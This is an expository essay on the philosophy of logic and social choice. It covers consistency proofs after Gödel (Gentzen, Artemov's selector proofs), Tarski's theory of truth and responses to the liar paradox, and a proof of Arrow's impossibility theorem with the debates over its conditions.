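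Nobody can prove outright that PA can reproduce every finitary proof, since "finitary" has no agreed definition, but every serious attempt to define it supports this premise. In 1981 William Tait identified finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. It has no quantifiers, and its functions are those that a computer can calculate with loops whose length is fixed before they start. Georg Kreisel had earlier proposed a broader definition, but PA can still reproduce each proof that is finitary in this sense. The practice of Hilbert's circle also fits the premise. In 1924 his student Wilhelm Ackermann used a form of induction that primitive recursive arithmetic cannot justify, but PA can.

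### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, who had worked with Hilbert's group in Göttingen, proved that PA is consistent. His proof uses induction up to the ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero), a principle that PA lacks.

A game illustrates what such principles assert. You hold two whole numbers, a and b. At each turn you either lower b, or lower a and replace b with any number you like. The game always ends, because a can fall only finitely many times, and b can fall only finitely many times in between, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Ordinals measure games of this kind, and this one has the ordinal ω², where ω is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. Longer lists of numbers give ω³, ω⁴ and so on, and more complicated positions give ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on. The first ordinal above all of these is ε₀. Induction up to ε₀ amounts to the principle that no game with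 positions below ε₀ goes on for ever.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and showed how to transform any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. One such proof would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which induction up to ε₀ rules out. The rest of the argument is finitary even by Tait's strict definition. PA can justify the same kind of induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself, since it would then prove its own consistency.

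Someone who counts induction up to ε₀ as finitary must reject the bridge premise, and Gentzen thought the principle was in the spirit of Hilbert's standpoint. This view has some support, because we can write the ordinals below ε₀ as finite strings and compare any two of them mechanically. But the claim that every descent through these ordinals ends covers infinitely many possible descents, so we cannot verify it by inspecting strings. Most logicians therefore think that Gentzen went beyond finitary means. Alfred Tarski joked that the proof had made the consistency of arithmetic more evident to him by at most an epsilon, meaning a tiny quantity. Logicians have extended the method to stronger systems with larger ordinals, but nobody has yet done so for the usual axioms of set theory.

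### Whether the formula expresses consistency

Other replies accept that PA can formalise finitary reasoning, but deny that a consistency proof would have to end in the formula Con(PA). Michael Detlefsen defended Hilbert in this way from 1979 on, questioning whether a Hilbertian must accept the three conditions on provability that the second theorem uses. Suppose, adapting Rosser's idea, we count something as a proof of A only if no proof with a smaller code proves ¬A. If PA is consistent, the same formulas are provable as before. But PA can now prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, it can check that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a proof of 0 = 1, and any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code does not count.

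This kind of consistency is too easy to prove. In a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) pointed out that even quite weak systems can prove it for many systems that are in fact inconsistent, as long as the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1. Hilbert was not after a guarantee that an inconsistent system can also obtain. In the same discussion, Chow (2019) wrote in *Forward* that Detlefsen had not convinced him that anything was wrong with the usual formula.

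Artemov makes a different proposal, first put forward in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), that keeps the usual notion of proof. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of other structures, called nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models Con(PA) is false, because an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it codes no finite sequence of formulas. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. He takes that claim to be the infinite series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

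If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by calculation. Artemov agrees that this is too little, because it leaves open whether PA can show that it does so. He asks for what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a computable function s, the selector, and a proof in PA that for every x, s(x) is a proof of C(x) in PA. His selector works on one derivation at a time. A derivation D contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has an upper limit. PA can define truth for formulas up to any such limit, although not for all formulas at once. It can then show that the axioms in D are true in this limited sense, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

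Nobody now seems to dispute the mathematics. Heck first objected, in *Provability of Consistency* (2019), that the proof could not be carried out in PA as stated, but about a week later accepted that PA proves what Artemov needs. Chow thought the idea was old, since logicians had long known that PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. Grobner extends the construction to set theory and traces much of its technical content to Pavel Pudlák's 1986 work.

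The dispute is about whether this amounts to proving consistency. Heck showed that there is a much simpler selector, which checks whether a given number n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the calculation gives a proof of C(n). If it does, everything is provable, including C(n). PA proves that this always works, and the same reasoning applies to PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, which is plainly inconsistent. Artemov agrees that the simple selector offers only a "fake proof" in the second case. He requires the proof to contain a genuine argument that D is free of contradictions, and notes that his opponents also need an informal judgement, for instance to reject Rosser-style consistency formulas. Heck later replied that Artemov's proof is simply an informal version of a proof of the weaker notion.

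Artemov is right that no purely formal test separates good consistency statements from contrived ones. But we still have to infer "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from "PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA can prove that this inference holds for any particular n, but not for all n at once, because it would then prove Con(PA). Someone who already trusts PA will not mind, but they didn't need a consistency proof. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the system.

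Hilbert wanted to use a system we trust to justify a stronger one that we don't, and selector proofs help little with that. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. By a theorem of Martin Löb, PA proves a sentence of the form "if A is provable, then A" only if it proves A, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. Set theory proves everything that PA + Con(PA) does, so PA has no selector proof of the consistency of set theory either. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that PA has selector proofs of the consistency of some slightly stronger systems, and suggests using selector proofs to compare systems.

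In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov calls the cancellation of Hilbert's programme premature, and by 2026 he writes that his results vindicate it. Grobner concludes, more modestly, that selector proofs fall between checking the sentences C(n) one by one and proving Con(PA), and that they do not challenge Gödel's theorem. Selector proofs have been proved to exist, but the claim that they vindicate Hilbert is disputed.

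Other arguments against the programme do not use Con(PA). Suppose a mechanical system can capture finitary reasoning. By the first theorem, that system leaves some sentence like G unproved, and G has the form of a finitary general statement, namely that no number codes a proof of G. Set theory proves that statement. So infinite mathematics yields finitary truths that finitary reasoning cannot reach, contrary to the idea that infinite mathematics is only a convenient shortcut. Detlefsen argued that Hilbert needed only that infinite mathematics never lead to a false finitary statement. Kripke argued in 2022 that Hilbert's own method for proving consistency could not have succeeded for PA, for reasons unrelated to the second theorem.

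According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, philosophers and logicians generally take Gödel's work to show that the programme cannot be carried out. This refutation of the original programme is accepted but not proved, because it relies on a premise about an informal notion. However, the dissenters have not produced a consistency proof for set theory, or even for arithmetic, that others recognise as finitary.

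### What survives of the programme

Gödel's theorem rules out a finitary consistency proof for all of classical mathematics, but parts of classical mathematics do have such a proof. The best-known example is the system WKL₀. It adds to a weak theory of computable sets the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each point has an infinite path. No computer program can find such a path in every case. WKL₀ can prove that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, along with many other theorems that mathematicians use daily.

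In the 1970s Harvey Friedman showed that WKL₀ is conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic for statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check what follows for any given x and y. If WKL₀ proves such a statement, so does primitive recursive arithmetic, without mentioning infinite sets. Wilfried Sieg later gave a finitary proof of this fact. So when WKL₀ proves these statements using infinite sets, the sets are a dispensable shortcut, much as Hilbert hoped. In 1988 Stephen Simpson described such results as partial realisations of Hilbert's programme.

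These results depend on Tait's view that primitive recursive arithmetic is finitary. Few dispute this, since most of the argument is over whether finitary reasoning extends further. The results also cover only part of mathematics. WKL₀ cannot prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, and adding this theorem gives a system at least as strong as PA.

Logicians have also replaced Hilbert's second step with weaker demands, and ask which principles suffice to justify a given system. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen each showed that PA is consistent if intuitionistic arithmetic is, so anyone who trusts Brouwer's kind of arithmetic can trust the classical kind. Gentzen's later proof also answers this question, and the ordinals he introduced remain a standard measure of a system's strength. Given these results, few informed people would claim that nothing of the programme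 survives. That claim is disputed on the scale used here, and the theorems about WKL₀ are good reason to think it false.

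## Checking whether a definition answers the question: Tarski on truth

Gödel's sentence G holds exactly when Peano arithmetic has no proof of G. If we replace provability with truth, we get the liar paradox, in which a sentence holds exactly when it is not true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1901–1983) turned this paradox into a proof that arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. He also showed how to define truth for a formal language in a richer one. Logicians no longer dispute either result, but philosophers still disagree about whether his definition tells us what truth is.

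### The liar paradox

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The T-schema is the principle that, whatever sentence we put in place of P,

"P" is true if and only if P.

Tarski's T-schema leads to a contradiction in four steps, although it yields such trivial-looking sentences as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

1. By the T-schema, "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true.
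2. The sentence "L is not true" is L itself.
3. So L is true if and only if L is not true.
4. Either L is true or it is not, and by step 3 it is then both.

In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 0. Answering that L is neither true nor false doesn't help, because then L is not true, which is what L states, so L is true after all. The paradox also arises without a sentence that refers to itself, for example if the front of a card reads "The sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "The sentence on the front is not true".

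Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, traced the contradiction to two assumptions. One is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The other is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that obeys the T-schema for all of them. He was unwilling to change elementary logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages.

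### The undefinability theorem

Tarski's theorem is that no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly those numbers that code true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose that T(x) were such a formula. Then for every sentence A, the sentence T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A would be true. By the diagonal lemma, applied to ¬T(x), there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ ¬T(⌜D⌝)

PA proves only truths about the whole numbers, so this sentence is true. By our supposition, T(⌜D⌝) ↔ D is also true. So T(⌜D⌝) is true if and only if ¬T(⌜D⌝) is, which is impossible.

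This proof assumes that the axioms of PA are true, but a variant assumes only consistency. If a system containing PA proved T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of its own language, it would prove T(⌜D⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜D⌝), so it would be inconsistent. Incompleteness also follows quickly from the theorem. The language of arithmetic has a formula that defines provability in PA but none that defines truth, so the provable sentences cannot be the same as the true ones. Since PA proves only truths, some truth must be unprovable in PA.

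The theorem counts as proved. It does not imply that truth in arithmetic is indefinable by any means, because set theory can define it.

### Convention T and a small example

Tarski distinguished the object language, for which we are defining truth, from the metalanguage, in which we state the definition. He counted a definition as adequate if it implies every sentence of the form "X is true if and only if p", where X names a sentence of the object language and p is that sentence, or its translation, in the metalanguage. This condition is now called Convention T, and sentences of this form are called T-sentences. The same sentences are true under any two definitions that satisfy Convention T.

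For a language with ten sentences, we could define truth by writing out ten T-sentences. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so the definition has to use the structure of the sentences. One small example is a language about cities with two names, k for Cologne and w for Vienna, and one predicate, R, for "lies on the Rhine". It also has ¬, ∀ and a single variable x, which ranges only over cities. The metalanguage is English.

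The sentence ∀xRx contains no smaller sentence. Its part Rx is neither true nor false by itself, although it holds of some cities and not of others. Tarski therefore defined a relation of satisfaction between objects and formulas, and then defined truth by means of it. For any city c:

- c satisfies Rk if and only if Cologne lies on the Rhine;
- c satisfies Rw if and only if Vienna lies on the Rhine;
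- c satisfies Rx if and only if c lies on the Rhine;
- c satisfies ¬A if and only if c does not satisfy A;
- c satisfies ∀xA if and only if every city satisfies A.

A sentence is true if and only if every city satisfies it. For example, a city satisfies ¬∀x¬Rx if and only if it does not satisfy ∀x¬Rx, which means that not every city satisfies ¬Rx. This holds if and only if at least one city satisfies Rx, meaning that at least one city lies on the Rhine. That condition does not depend on the city we began with, so either every city satisfies the sentence or none does. The definition thus implies that ¬∀x¬Rx is true if and only if some city lies on the Rhine, as Convention T requires. A language with more variables works in the same way, except that sequences of objects, one for each variable, satisfy the formulas.

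These clauses use the word "satisfies" on both sides. We can remove it by saying that c satisfies A if and only if some relation obeys all the clauses and holds between c and A. For arithmetic, such a relation is an infinite set of pairs, but the language of arithmetic has variables for numbers and none for infinite sets. This is why the metalanguage has to be richer than the object language.

In 1956 Tarski and Robert Vaught published a version for model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make given sentences true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. In this version the objects and the meanings of the names and predicates can vary from one structure to another. The previous section's claim that Con(PA) is false in some nonstandard models relies on it. Logicians also use it to define logical consequence, by which a sentence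 follows from others if it is true in every structure in which they all are. Linguists use clauses like those above to work out how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts. Such definitions have been proved to satisfy Convention T, and their value in logic and semantics is accepted.

### Whether the definition says what truth is

Tarski presented his definition as more than a technical tool, writing that it aimed "to catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion". But he did not insist on the word "true", and said he would not be hurt if a congress of truth theorists reserved it for some other notion and called his "frue". In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers thought truth was too obscure for science. Tarski's work changed their minds because his definitions contain no undefined terms such as "refers" or "true".

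Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that they had been persuaded too easily. The clauses for Rk and Rw avoid the word "refers" only because we have already written in what k and w refer to. For names and predicates, Tarski's method amounts to a list. Field compared this with valence, the number that chemists assign to an element to predict how it combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why the atoms have those numbers, as physicists later did. If such a list were enough, he added, we could also show that witchcraft is compatible with physics, because if witches cast only finitely many spells, we can define "casts a spell on" by listing each witch with her victim.

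Field preferred a version that keeps the word "refers", on which Rk is true if and only if R applies to whatever k refers to. He thought explaining truth through reference was an important achievement. This version also has a practical advantage, since adding a name to the language does not require a new definition. But reference still needs an explanation, perhaps in terms of the causal links Kripke had proposed between speakers and things.

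John Etchemendy and Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in the 1980s. Under Tarski's definition, it follows from logic and the spelling of the sentence alone that Rk is true if and only if Cologne lies on the Rhine. But this should depend on how people use the symbols. If they had used R for "lies on the Danube", Rk would have been false, but it would still have counted as true under the definition because Cologne would still have been on the Rhine. In effect, calling Rk true in Tarski's sense only makes a claim about geography, whereas we ordinarily take it to be partly a claim about the language.

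A defender can reply that a language's identity depends partly on what its words mean, so people who used R for the Danube would be speaking another language, which would need another definition. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people count as speaking one of these languages and not the other, which is Field's question again. Donald Davidson avoided the problem by treating truth as a notion we already understand and using clauses like Tarski's as testable claims about what a community's sentences mean. This approach has been fruitful, but it cannot also serve as a definition of truth.

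Tarski's method provably determines which sentences of a suitable formal language are true, but philosophers dispute whether it also explains what truth is for languages in general.

### Correspondence theorists and deflationists

Correspondence theorists hold that a sentence is true because it agrees with reality, and Tarski described his own conception as a modernised form of this classical idea. Putnam reported that many people thought Tarski had made as much sense of the idea as anyone could hope for, and argued that they were mistaken. Satisfaction connects expressions with objects, but every true sentence is satisfied by all objects, so satisfaction does not match each truth with its own fact. The clauses for names and predicates connect language with particular parts of the world. If those clauses merely list what each term refers to, the definition gives correspondence theorists little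 support until they add a theory of reference.

Deflationists hold that there is nothing more to know about the nature of truth than the T-schema, or something close to it. They think we need the word "true" mainly to generalise. Someone who accepts a theory with infinitely many consequences cannot assert them one at a time, but can say "Everything that follows from the theory is true". Deflationists also accept Tarski's list of what names refer to as complete, because they think nothing more informative needs to be said about the reference of "Köln" than that it refers to Cologne. Field himself later took this side. Both sides can accept every clause of Tarski's definition, so it cannot settle which is right.

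The liar paradox is awkward for deflationists because they cannot keep both the whole T-schema and classical logic. Paul Horwich proposed keeping all the instances of the schema that cause no trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011, revised July 2026) describes Vann McGee's 1992 reply that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as consistency allows, and that no computer program could list the instances kept in any of them. "All the harmless instances" therefore does not describe one definite collection.

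In the late 1990s Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland gave another argument. If truth is as insubstantial as deflationists say, adding it to a theory should be conservative, meaning that it yields no new results about anything else. Suppose we add a predicate "true" to PA, with general clauses such as "a negation is true if and only if the sentence it negates is not", and allow it in induction. Artemov's argument that a single derivation never reaches 0 = 1 then works for all derivations at once, by induction on their length, because "true" now covers formulas of every complexity. So the extended theory proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

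Deflationists could add only the T-sentences for arithmetic. This is conservative, because a proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, and PA can define a predicate that works for those few. But the theory is too weak to serve the purpose that deflationists assign to truth. For each particular sentence of arithmetic, it proves that either the sentence or its negation is true, but it does not prove that this holds for all sentences of arithmetic. Tarski noticed this weakness himself.

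Field answered in 1999 that the new arithmetic comes from extending induction to formulas containing "true". Without that step, the general clauses are conservative over PA. Induction holds for every property because of what the whole numbers are like. This is right, but the new theorems need both the clauses and the extended induction. If we add a new predicate with no clauses about its meaning and allow it in induction, we get no new arithmetic, so the clauses about truth contribute to the result.

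A deflationist can also deny being committed to conservativeness. Lavinia Picollo and Thomas Schindler characterise truth by its role in generalising, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a view can accept principles stronger than the T-schema. Shapiro and Ketland's argument does not refute this version, but it counts against the claim that truth adds nothing. Deflationism, like the correspondence theory, is disputed. A later section reports surveys of philosophers' views on truth.

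### The hierarchy of languages and ordinary speech

Tarski's way of avoiding the liar paradox leads to a hierarchy in which we define truth for each language in the next one up. He did not offer this as an account of English, which has no exactly specified structure. Applied to English, it would make "true" ambiguous, with "true₁" for sentences that do not mention truth, "true₂" for sentences that may contain "true₁", and so on.

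Kripke pointed out in 1975 that ordinary speakers could not keep to such levels. Suppose two witnesses each tell a court that everything the other has said there is true. Each witness's "true" must then have a higher level than any "true" in the other's testimony, which is impossible. But their statements may be harmless. If the first witness also said that the getaway car was red, and it was blue, any juror could work out that both endorsements are false. The second witness's endorsement covers the false statement about the car, and the first witness's covers the second's false endorsement.

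A sentence can also be paradoxical by accident, as Charles Parsons noted. Someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on an empty blackboard has produced a liar sentence if, unknown to them, they are in room 101. No rule of grammar could exclude the sentence, because it is harmless in any other room. Tyler Burge suggested in 1979 that context sets the level of "true", as it determines whom "she" refers to. This helps with the witnesses, but there is little independent evidence that "true" has such a hidden level, and Burge must still forbid the phrase "true at some level", which would bring the paradox back. The hierarchy is disputed as an account of ordinary speech, and few now defend it in its original form.

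### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke's own theory has a single word "true" that applies to sentences containing it. He builds up its meaning in stages, with one list for true sentences and one for false sentences, both empty at first. At each stage we evaluate every sentence we can and add it to the proper list. The sentence "'A' is true" is true if A is already on the true list, false if A is on the false list, and otherwise has no value. A negation has the opposite value to the sentence it negates, or none if that sentence has none. A sentence beginning with "every" is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise has no value.

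In the court case, "The car was red" joins the false list at the first stage, since it does not depend on what is true in the testimony. The second witness's endorsement joins the false list at the second stage, and the first witness's at the third. Sentences never leave a list, because longer lists can only give values to sentences that had none. If we continue through infinitely many stages, pooling the lists when necessary, we eventually reach a stage that adds nothing, because there is a limit to how many sentences can be added. At this fixed point, A and "'A' is true" always have the same status.

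The liar sentence L never gets a value, because to evaluate "L is not true" we would already need L on one of the lists, and L can get there only if we have evaluated it. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this process. According to *Notes to Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026), there are many other fixed points, and they can give values to sentences that are not grounded. For example, we can start with "This sentence is true" on either list without contradiction.

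Kripke's language contains its own truth predicate, but this does not conflict with Tarski's theorem because the language's logic is not classical. If L is the liar sentence, "L or not L" has no value, and neither does the T-sentence for L if we read "if and only if" in the standard way. The sentence "L is not true" also has no value in Kripke's language, so we must use a metalanguage to say that L is not true, and part of Tarski's hierarchy remains.

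One can restore classical logic by counting every sentence not on the true list as not true. Then "L is not true" holds. But "L is not true" is L, so this theory asserts both L and that L is not true.

### The price of the alternatives

The revision theory of Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap treats the T-schema as a circular definition. We start with any guess about which sentences are true, apply the schema to revise it, and repeat. "Snow is white" soon settles as true, while the liar sentence switches between true and false forever. The theory keeps classical logic, but it gives "true" only a rule for revising guesses, not a definite set of sentences to which it applies.

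Field's 2008 theory is paracomplete, meaning that the law "A or not A" fails for some sentences. It improves on Kripke's by adding a new kind of "if" that makes every T-sentence hold. Field introduces "determinately true" to say what is wrong with paradoxical sentences. He needs infinitely many such notions, each stronger than the one before, because a sentence can state that it is itself not determinately true.

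Graham Priest is a dialetheist, someone who accepts some contradictions as true. He holds that the liar sentence is both true and not true, and he keeps "A or not A" and the T-schema. He has to give up the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, and with it the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". He also has trouble saying that an ordinary sentence is only true. He would naturally say that it is not false, but for a dialetheist that does not rule out its also being false.

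Those who prefer classical logic can restrict the T-schema to sentences that are healthy in some sense. William Reinhardt in 1986 and Andrew Bacon in 2015 noticed a general difficulty with this. Let C be the sentence "C is not both healthy and true". If C did not hold, it would be healthy and true, so by the restricted schema it would hold. So C holds. But if C were healthy, it would be true by the schema, and so both healthy and true, which contradicts C. So the theory proves C and also proves that C is not healthy.

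Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach's 2024 theory is one of the strongest of this kind. It can prove that liar sentences are not determinate, which several earlier theories could not, but it too proves a sentence that it classes as indeterminate. Some philosophers see this as a new form of the paradox. Others reply that we should expect a sentence like C to be provable without being a healthy truth, and that any classical theory has to accept this. None of these theories is generally accepted as the solution to the liar paradox.

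## Checking a theorem's conditions: Arrow's impossibility theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method that meets certain conditions can combine people's rankings of several options into one ranking for the group. The version in his 1951 book was wrong, but nobody now disputes the corrected theorem. People do dispute whether a good voting method has to meet Arrow's conditions, and whether elections can reveal what the people want.

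### The Condorcet cycle

Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C as follows, with the best first:

- Ann: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Carla: C, A, B

Ann and Carla prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Ben and Carla prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters would rather have another. If the group votes on one pair and then votes between the winner and the remaining option, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

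The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. The example has no Condorcet winner, the modern term for an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda examined particular voting methods one by one. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a method might have to meet, and asked which methods meet them.

### The conditions

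A ranking may contain ties, but it must compare every two options and be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. Let xRᵢy mean that voter i ranks x at least as high as y, and xPᵢy that voter i ranks x strictly above y. A profile lists one ranking for each voter. A rule, in Arrow's sense, assigns a group preference to each profile, and R and P without a subscript stand for the group's preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on such a rule:

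- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile (R₁, …, Rₙ). Counting ties, a voter can rank three options in 13 ways, so with three voters there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- Group ranking: the result is always a ranking. It compares every two options, and (xRy ∧ yRz) → xRz.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks x strictly above y, so does the group. In symbols, ∀i(xPᵢy) → xPy.
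- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y. If two profiles R and R′ satisfy xRᵢy ↔ xR′ᵢy and yRᵢx ↔ yR′ᵢx for every voter i, then xRy ↔ xR′y and yRx ↔ yR′x.
- No dictator: there is no voter k such that xPₖy → xPy in every profile and for all x and y.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and finitely many voters. Majority voting meets them all if there are only two options, but with three options and three voters it fails the group ranking condition because of Condorcet's cycle.

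### A proof

A group of voters G is decisive for x over y if x is above y in the social ranking whenever every member of G ranks x above y. G is barely decisive for x over y if x is above y in the social ranking whenever every member of G ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x.

First, a group that is barely decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose G is barely decisive for x over y, and let z be another option. Take any profile in which members of G rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The electorate ranks x above y because G is barely decisive, and y above z by weak Pareto, so it ranks x above z. Voters outside G may rank x and z in any order, so by independence the electorate ranks x above z whenever the members of G do. Thus G is decisive for x over z.

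Similarly, suppose members of G rank z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks z and y above x. The electorate then ranks z above x by weak Pareto and x above y as before, so G is decisive for z over y. We can therefore replace either member of a pair with a third option, and repeating this shows that G is decisive for every pair. For example, we can go from "x over y" to "x over z", then to "y over z", and then to "y over x".

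Second, every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Divide G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one voter in each, and consider Condorcet's profile again:

- G₁: x, y, z
- G₂: y, z, x
- everyone else: z, x, y

All members of G rank y above z, so the electorate does too. If the electorate also ranks x above z, then G₁ is barely decisive for x over z, because only its members have that preference. If it does not, it ranks z at least as high as x, and therefore y above x. Only members of G₂ rank y above x, so G₂ is barely decisive for y over x. In either case, by the first step, one of the two parts is decisive for every pair.

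Weak Pareto implies that all the voters together are decisive. Since there are finitely many voters, we can keep passing to smaller decisive groups until only one voter is left, and that voter is a dictator.

With infinitely many voters, the groups can keep shrinking forever, and Peter Fishburn proved that a rule can then meet all the conditions. According to *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025), Mihara later showed that no computable rule does. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes the link with Condorcet more direct. It extends a proof by D'Antoni to rankings with ties, and proves that any rule meeting the other conditions yields a cycle for some profile.

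### Blau's correction

Arrow published an early version in 1950 and the general theorem in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. In the book he assumed only that voters could rank some three of the options in every possible way, which is a weaker condition than an unrestricted domain. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that this condition is too weak to prove the theorem.

Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d. Voters may rank a, b and c in any order, but each puts d either above all three or below all three. Let the group rank a, b and c as Ann does, and put d at the top if Ben does and at the bottom otherwise. The result is always a ranking, and it respects unanimous preferences. How the group ranks a and b depends only on how Ann ranks them, and how it ranks a and d depends only on how Ben ranks them. Neither is a dictator, because Ann has no say over d and Ben has no say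 over the rest. So this rule meets all the conditions. The proof fails at its first step because that step needs profiles with d between two other options, and there are none.

In the 1963 second edition of the book, Arrow required the rule to work for every profile. He also replaced two other conditions with weak Pareto. One was that raising an option in voters' rankings never lowers it in the group's. The other was that no group preference is fixed regardless of what the voters want.

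Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but argued that the essence of Arrow's argument survived. The example supports him, because Ann still dictates the order of a, b and c, the three options that voters can rank freely. Mathematicians have since proved the corrected theorem in many ways, and computers have checked some of the proofs.

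### Giving up a condition

In 1948 Duncan Black described a case in which majority voting never leads to a cycle. Suppose a committee is choosing the temperature of an office. Each member has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the number of members is odd, the middle member's favourite beats every other temperature. For example, the middle member and everyone with a cooler favourite will vote against a warmer temperature, and they are a majority. Black proved that majority voting also puts the other temperatures in a consistent order.

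With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. In Condorcet's profile, each option is last for somebody, so the preferences are not single-peaked however we line up the options. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves this as an exercise. Giving up unrestricted domain and allowing only single-peaked preferences saves majority voting, but only where one issue dominates. Voters who care about both taxes and immigration may have preferences that are not single-peaked under any ordering of the options.

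The group ranking condition can also be weakened. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a standard of rationality from individuals to groups, although a group has no mind that could be irrational. He also thought that cycles could be useful in a free society, since they prevent one majority from getting its way permanently. Arrow replied in 1963 that a transitive ranking makes the choice independent of the order in which the group considers the options. Charles Plott later showed that this independence requires only that strict preference be transitive, and Amartya Sen had proved in 1969 that some rules meet this weaker condition along with Arrow's others. But Allan Gibbard showed that all such rules create an oligarchy, which is not much better than a dictator, since its members get their way when they agree and can each veto a preference they oppose.

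In 1970 Sen showed that weak Pareto can conflict with individual liberty. Suppose there is one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the social ranking follows each man's preference about whether he himself reads the book, it puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so weak Pareto ranks them in that order, which completes a cycle. Someone who thinks such choices are nobody else's business therefore has a reason to give up weak Pareto.

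Arrow's definition of a dictator can include someone with no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a member of a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator, although he only follows others. The example depends on a restricted domain. If voters can have any preferences, a dictator wins even when everyone else disagrees.

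Independence has attracted the most criticism. The Borda count violates it because it gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose there are four options, and first place earns four points, second place three, and so on. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B has only 9 points and A wins, although all three voters still rank A and B as they did before. This also shows how a voter can gain by lying, and Borda is said to have replied to that criticism that his method was meant for honest people.

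Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. But independence compares different preferences over the same set of candidates, and in this example the preferences stay the same while the set changes. The condition also excludes information that many people would call relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the group's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, although he was on the ballot.

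A better argument for independence is that methods that violate it are open to strategic voting. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any method that chooses one winner from voters' rankings, with three or more options able to win, either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting a preference. So keeping independence does not make every method safe from strategic voting.

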